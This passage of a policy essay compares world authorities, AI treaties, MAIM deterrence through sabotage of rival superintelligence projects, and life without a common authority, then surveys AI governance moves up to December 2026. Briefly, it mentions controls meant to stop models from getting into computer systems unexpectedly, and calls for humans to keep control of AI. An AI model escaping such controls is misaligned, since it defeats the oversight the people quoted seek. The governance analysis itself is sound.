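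A treaty like this could stop a reckless race to superintelligence, a Type-2a danger. It could also prevent Type-1 attacks that nobody could design without the restricted systems. But it would do little about a weapon people already know how to make, and nothing about "worse global warming".

Noah Weinberger, who studied political science as an undergraduate, objected to the comparison in a reply to Kokotajlo. Five countries can veto any Security Council resolution. Russia has used its veto to protect itself over the war in Ukraine, and the United States has used its veto to protect allies. Weinberger thought a binding AGI treaty was a long way off unless those five lost their vetoes. He thought the United States and China could, in theory, still make a deal.

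Kokotajlo was comparing how powerful the two arrangements would be, and didn't propose giving the job to the Security Council. The objection still matters, because the countries with vetoes include the two most likely to build superintelligence. Great powers that agreed with each other could deny chips to a small country that refused to join, but would have no such easy way to deal with a refusal by one of their own. In *AI 2027*, an AI that neither government can redirect enforces the treaty, but nobody yet knows how to build one that both sides could trust.

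### Deterrence among rivals

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, assumes the great powers won't trust each other. It describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A country with the only superintelligence might invent weapons that defeat every other country's nuclear deterrent, and its rivals couldn't rely on a promise not to use them. They would therefore threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded, by hacking it or, if necessary, bombing its data centres. Each country would hold back because it expected the others to sabotage its project.

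The paper presents MAIM as a situation that may soon exist and that governments could make more stable, and denies calling for attacks. It contrasts MAIM with proposals for one country to seize a monopoly on superintelligence, or for someone to disable the world's AI chips.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* how this differs from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a saboteur stops the dangerous project itself, so the threat can work even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. They compare this approach to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The clearest trigger for sabotage would be a huge number of AIs designing their own successors without human involvement. Most projections suggest that process would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals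 time to respond.

If a country raced ahead anyway, the others would respond with increasingly severe sabotage. The country would have to divert money from research to protection, and its refusal to negotiate would make its intentions plain. Hendrycks and Khoja write that the others could then consider "sober next steps". They don't say what these are, but the options left against a country with well-protected data centres would presumably include war.

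All this depends on knowing what rivals are doing. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, because a better algorithm can matter just as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that had cost much less than its American rivals. American analysts might also make the opposite mistake, and see a bid for superintelligence when China is stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service.

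Even quite accurate analysts would make such mistakes if they watched enough projects. If there were 50 large but harmless projects, and analysts had a 2% chance of mistaking each one for a threat, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 64%. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that they want inspections to improve visibility. The problem does exist without MAIM, but a false alarm does more harm when governments have already prepared to respond with sabotage.

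*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that there may always be someone who hasn't heard of it. It also predicts that MAIM would be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will keep changing what a dangerous project looks like. Hendrycks and Khoja don't claim it would last, but they hope to gain some years in which states can replace spying and sabotage with inspections. They think rivals would accept a treaty more readily if each could already stop the other from breaking it.

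MAIM is meant to deter states, so *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on nonproliferation to stop terrorists, by keeping chips and model weights away from them. Neither policy does much about the country in Bostrom's argument, which merely fails to police its biologists. That country may have no AI project to sabotage, and its citizens may not need restricted chips.

### Doing without a common authority

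If defences were good enough, nobody would need to compel that state. One commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that very good vaccines, protective equipment or genetic improvements to the immune system would be enough to protect against a biological black ball. Another replies that Bostrom would agree there are many possible solutions.

In a 2018 response to Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that the danger was growing. He had yet to see a data series showing that small groups could do more and more damage with bombs, germs, planes or hacking, as many people in the technology industry were warning.

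He quoted Anders Sandberg, a researcher Bostrom thanks in the paper. Sandberg had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are, which rises extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb. But a nuclear weapon is about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47, and heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small groups can do.

This should make people more sceptical of claims that the world is steadily becoming more vulnerable. It is weaker evidence against a black ball, because a single discovery could break the trend. A graph ending in 1944 would have given no sign of the atomic bomb. A commenter on Hanson's post also observed that thieves don't pay what it cost to build a weapon, so that cost matters less for anything people can steal. This applies even more to model weights, which are very expensive to produce but cheap to copy.

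Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law", a legal saying about rules designed around extreme examples. Some unlikely disasters are a reason for more governance and others for less, and it may be very hard to weigh them against each other. He thinks existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and gives past policy on nanotechnology as an example. He would prioritize improving how institutions work, so that people get the benefits of governance with fewer of the drawbacks.

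Hanson and Bostrom both want better institutions, so they are closer here than they seem. But Bostrom's argument about timing implies that the world may have to rely on whatever institutions it has when the danger arrives. If Hanson is right about how badly those institutions work, giving them more power could make matters worse.

Without any common authority, countries would also have little protection from each other. Air filters don't stop an arms race, and a great many small polluters would keep polluting unless a cleaner technology became cheaper. The four arrangements compare as follows:

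| Arrangement | Lone attackers (Type-1) | First strikes and races (Type-2a) | Many small harms (Type-2b) | A state that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World authority or dominant superpower | Covered, if it makes every state police its citizens | Covered | Covered | It forces the state to comply |
| Treaty limited to AI | Only attacks that need restricted AI | The AI race | Not covered | Members withhold chips, but can do little against a great power |
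| Deterrence and nonproliferation | Partly covered | The AI race, for some years | Not covered | Rivals sabotage its AI projects |
| No common authority | Covered where defences work | Mostly not covered | Covered only if harmless alternatives are cheap | Other states protect themselves |

The table leaves out Type-0, the accidents that happen even when people coordinate well. An authority might prevent some related accidents, because a risky experiment becomes more likely when many actors can each decide to run it. Bostrom and two colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. If ten states each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging an experiment safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be about 40%, compared with 5% for a single authority with the same error rate.

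### The danger of having only one

A world of many states is only as safe as its most careless member, but under a single authority the world's freedom would depend on that authority never falling into the wrong hands. Bostrom calls this a single point of failure because a captured world government might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live. Unlike East Germans, who could compare their country with West Germany, its subjects would have no other state to compare it with.

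Even a 0.2% yearly chance of capture would add up to about 18% over a century and 86% over a thousand years. Bostrom also expects a world authority to reduce useful competition between states, and to be so remote from ordinary people that some might not consider it legitimate.

The weapons that an authority kept for emergencies would be particularly dangerous to lose. Bostrom notes that the leaders of the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. An authority strong enough to disarm a nuclear power would have to guard against a similar seizure of its own weapons.

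An agency with a narrow mandate, able to inspect laboratories and data centres but without an army, would be much less useful to a would-be dictator. But its members would have to enforce its decisions, and any of them could refuse. Structured transparency involves the same trade-off. The more someone fears tyranny relative to pathogens, the more vetoes they will want.

### What exists in December 2026

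Governments and companies have started on several agreements about AI, but none comes close to any of these authorities. On September 29, President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

On December 3 the AI labs agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The controls are partly meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Such controls would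 address incidents like the attack on Hugging Face more directly than they would stop someone seeking help with a pathogen.

Britain has a more international plan. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Most of the UN's members don't belong to the G20, so many countries could still hold out even if every G20 member signed.

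Amodei's proposals are stricter but national. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he outlined legislation that would put evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Congress hasn't passed such a law, and a US law would not by itself bind a developer in China.

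On November 21, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reports that the agreement took 13 years of discussion, that experts have two more years to write the text, and that governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. Bostrom had said that swarms of killer drones could create first-strike dangers.

The futures that accept strong institutions assume far more than this. Plan A, for example, depends on American and Chinese inspectors visiting each other's data centres. None of the four initiatives gives one country's inspectors the right to enter another's laboratories, and none can force a state to take part. If talks on an AI treaty began in 2027 and took as long as those on the autonomous weapons text, the treaty would be ready in 2042. Two governments can move much faster when they want to. The United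 States and Russia negotiated the New START nuclear treaty in about a year, but they already had long experience of inspecting each other's missiles.
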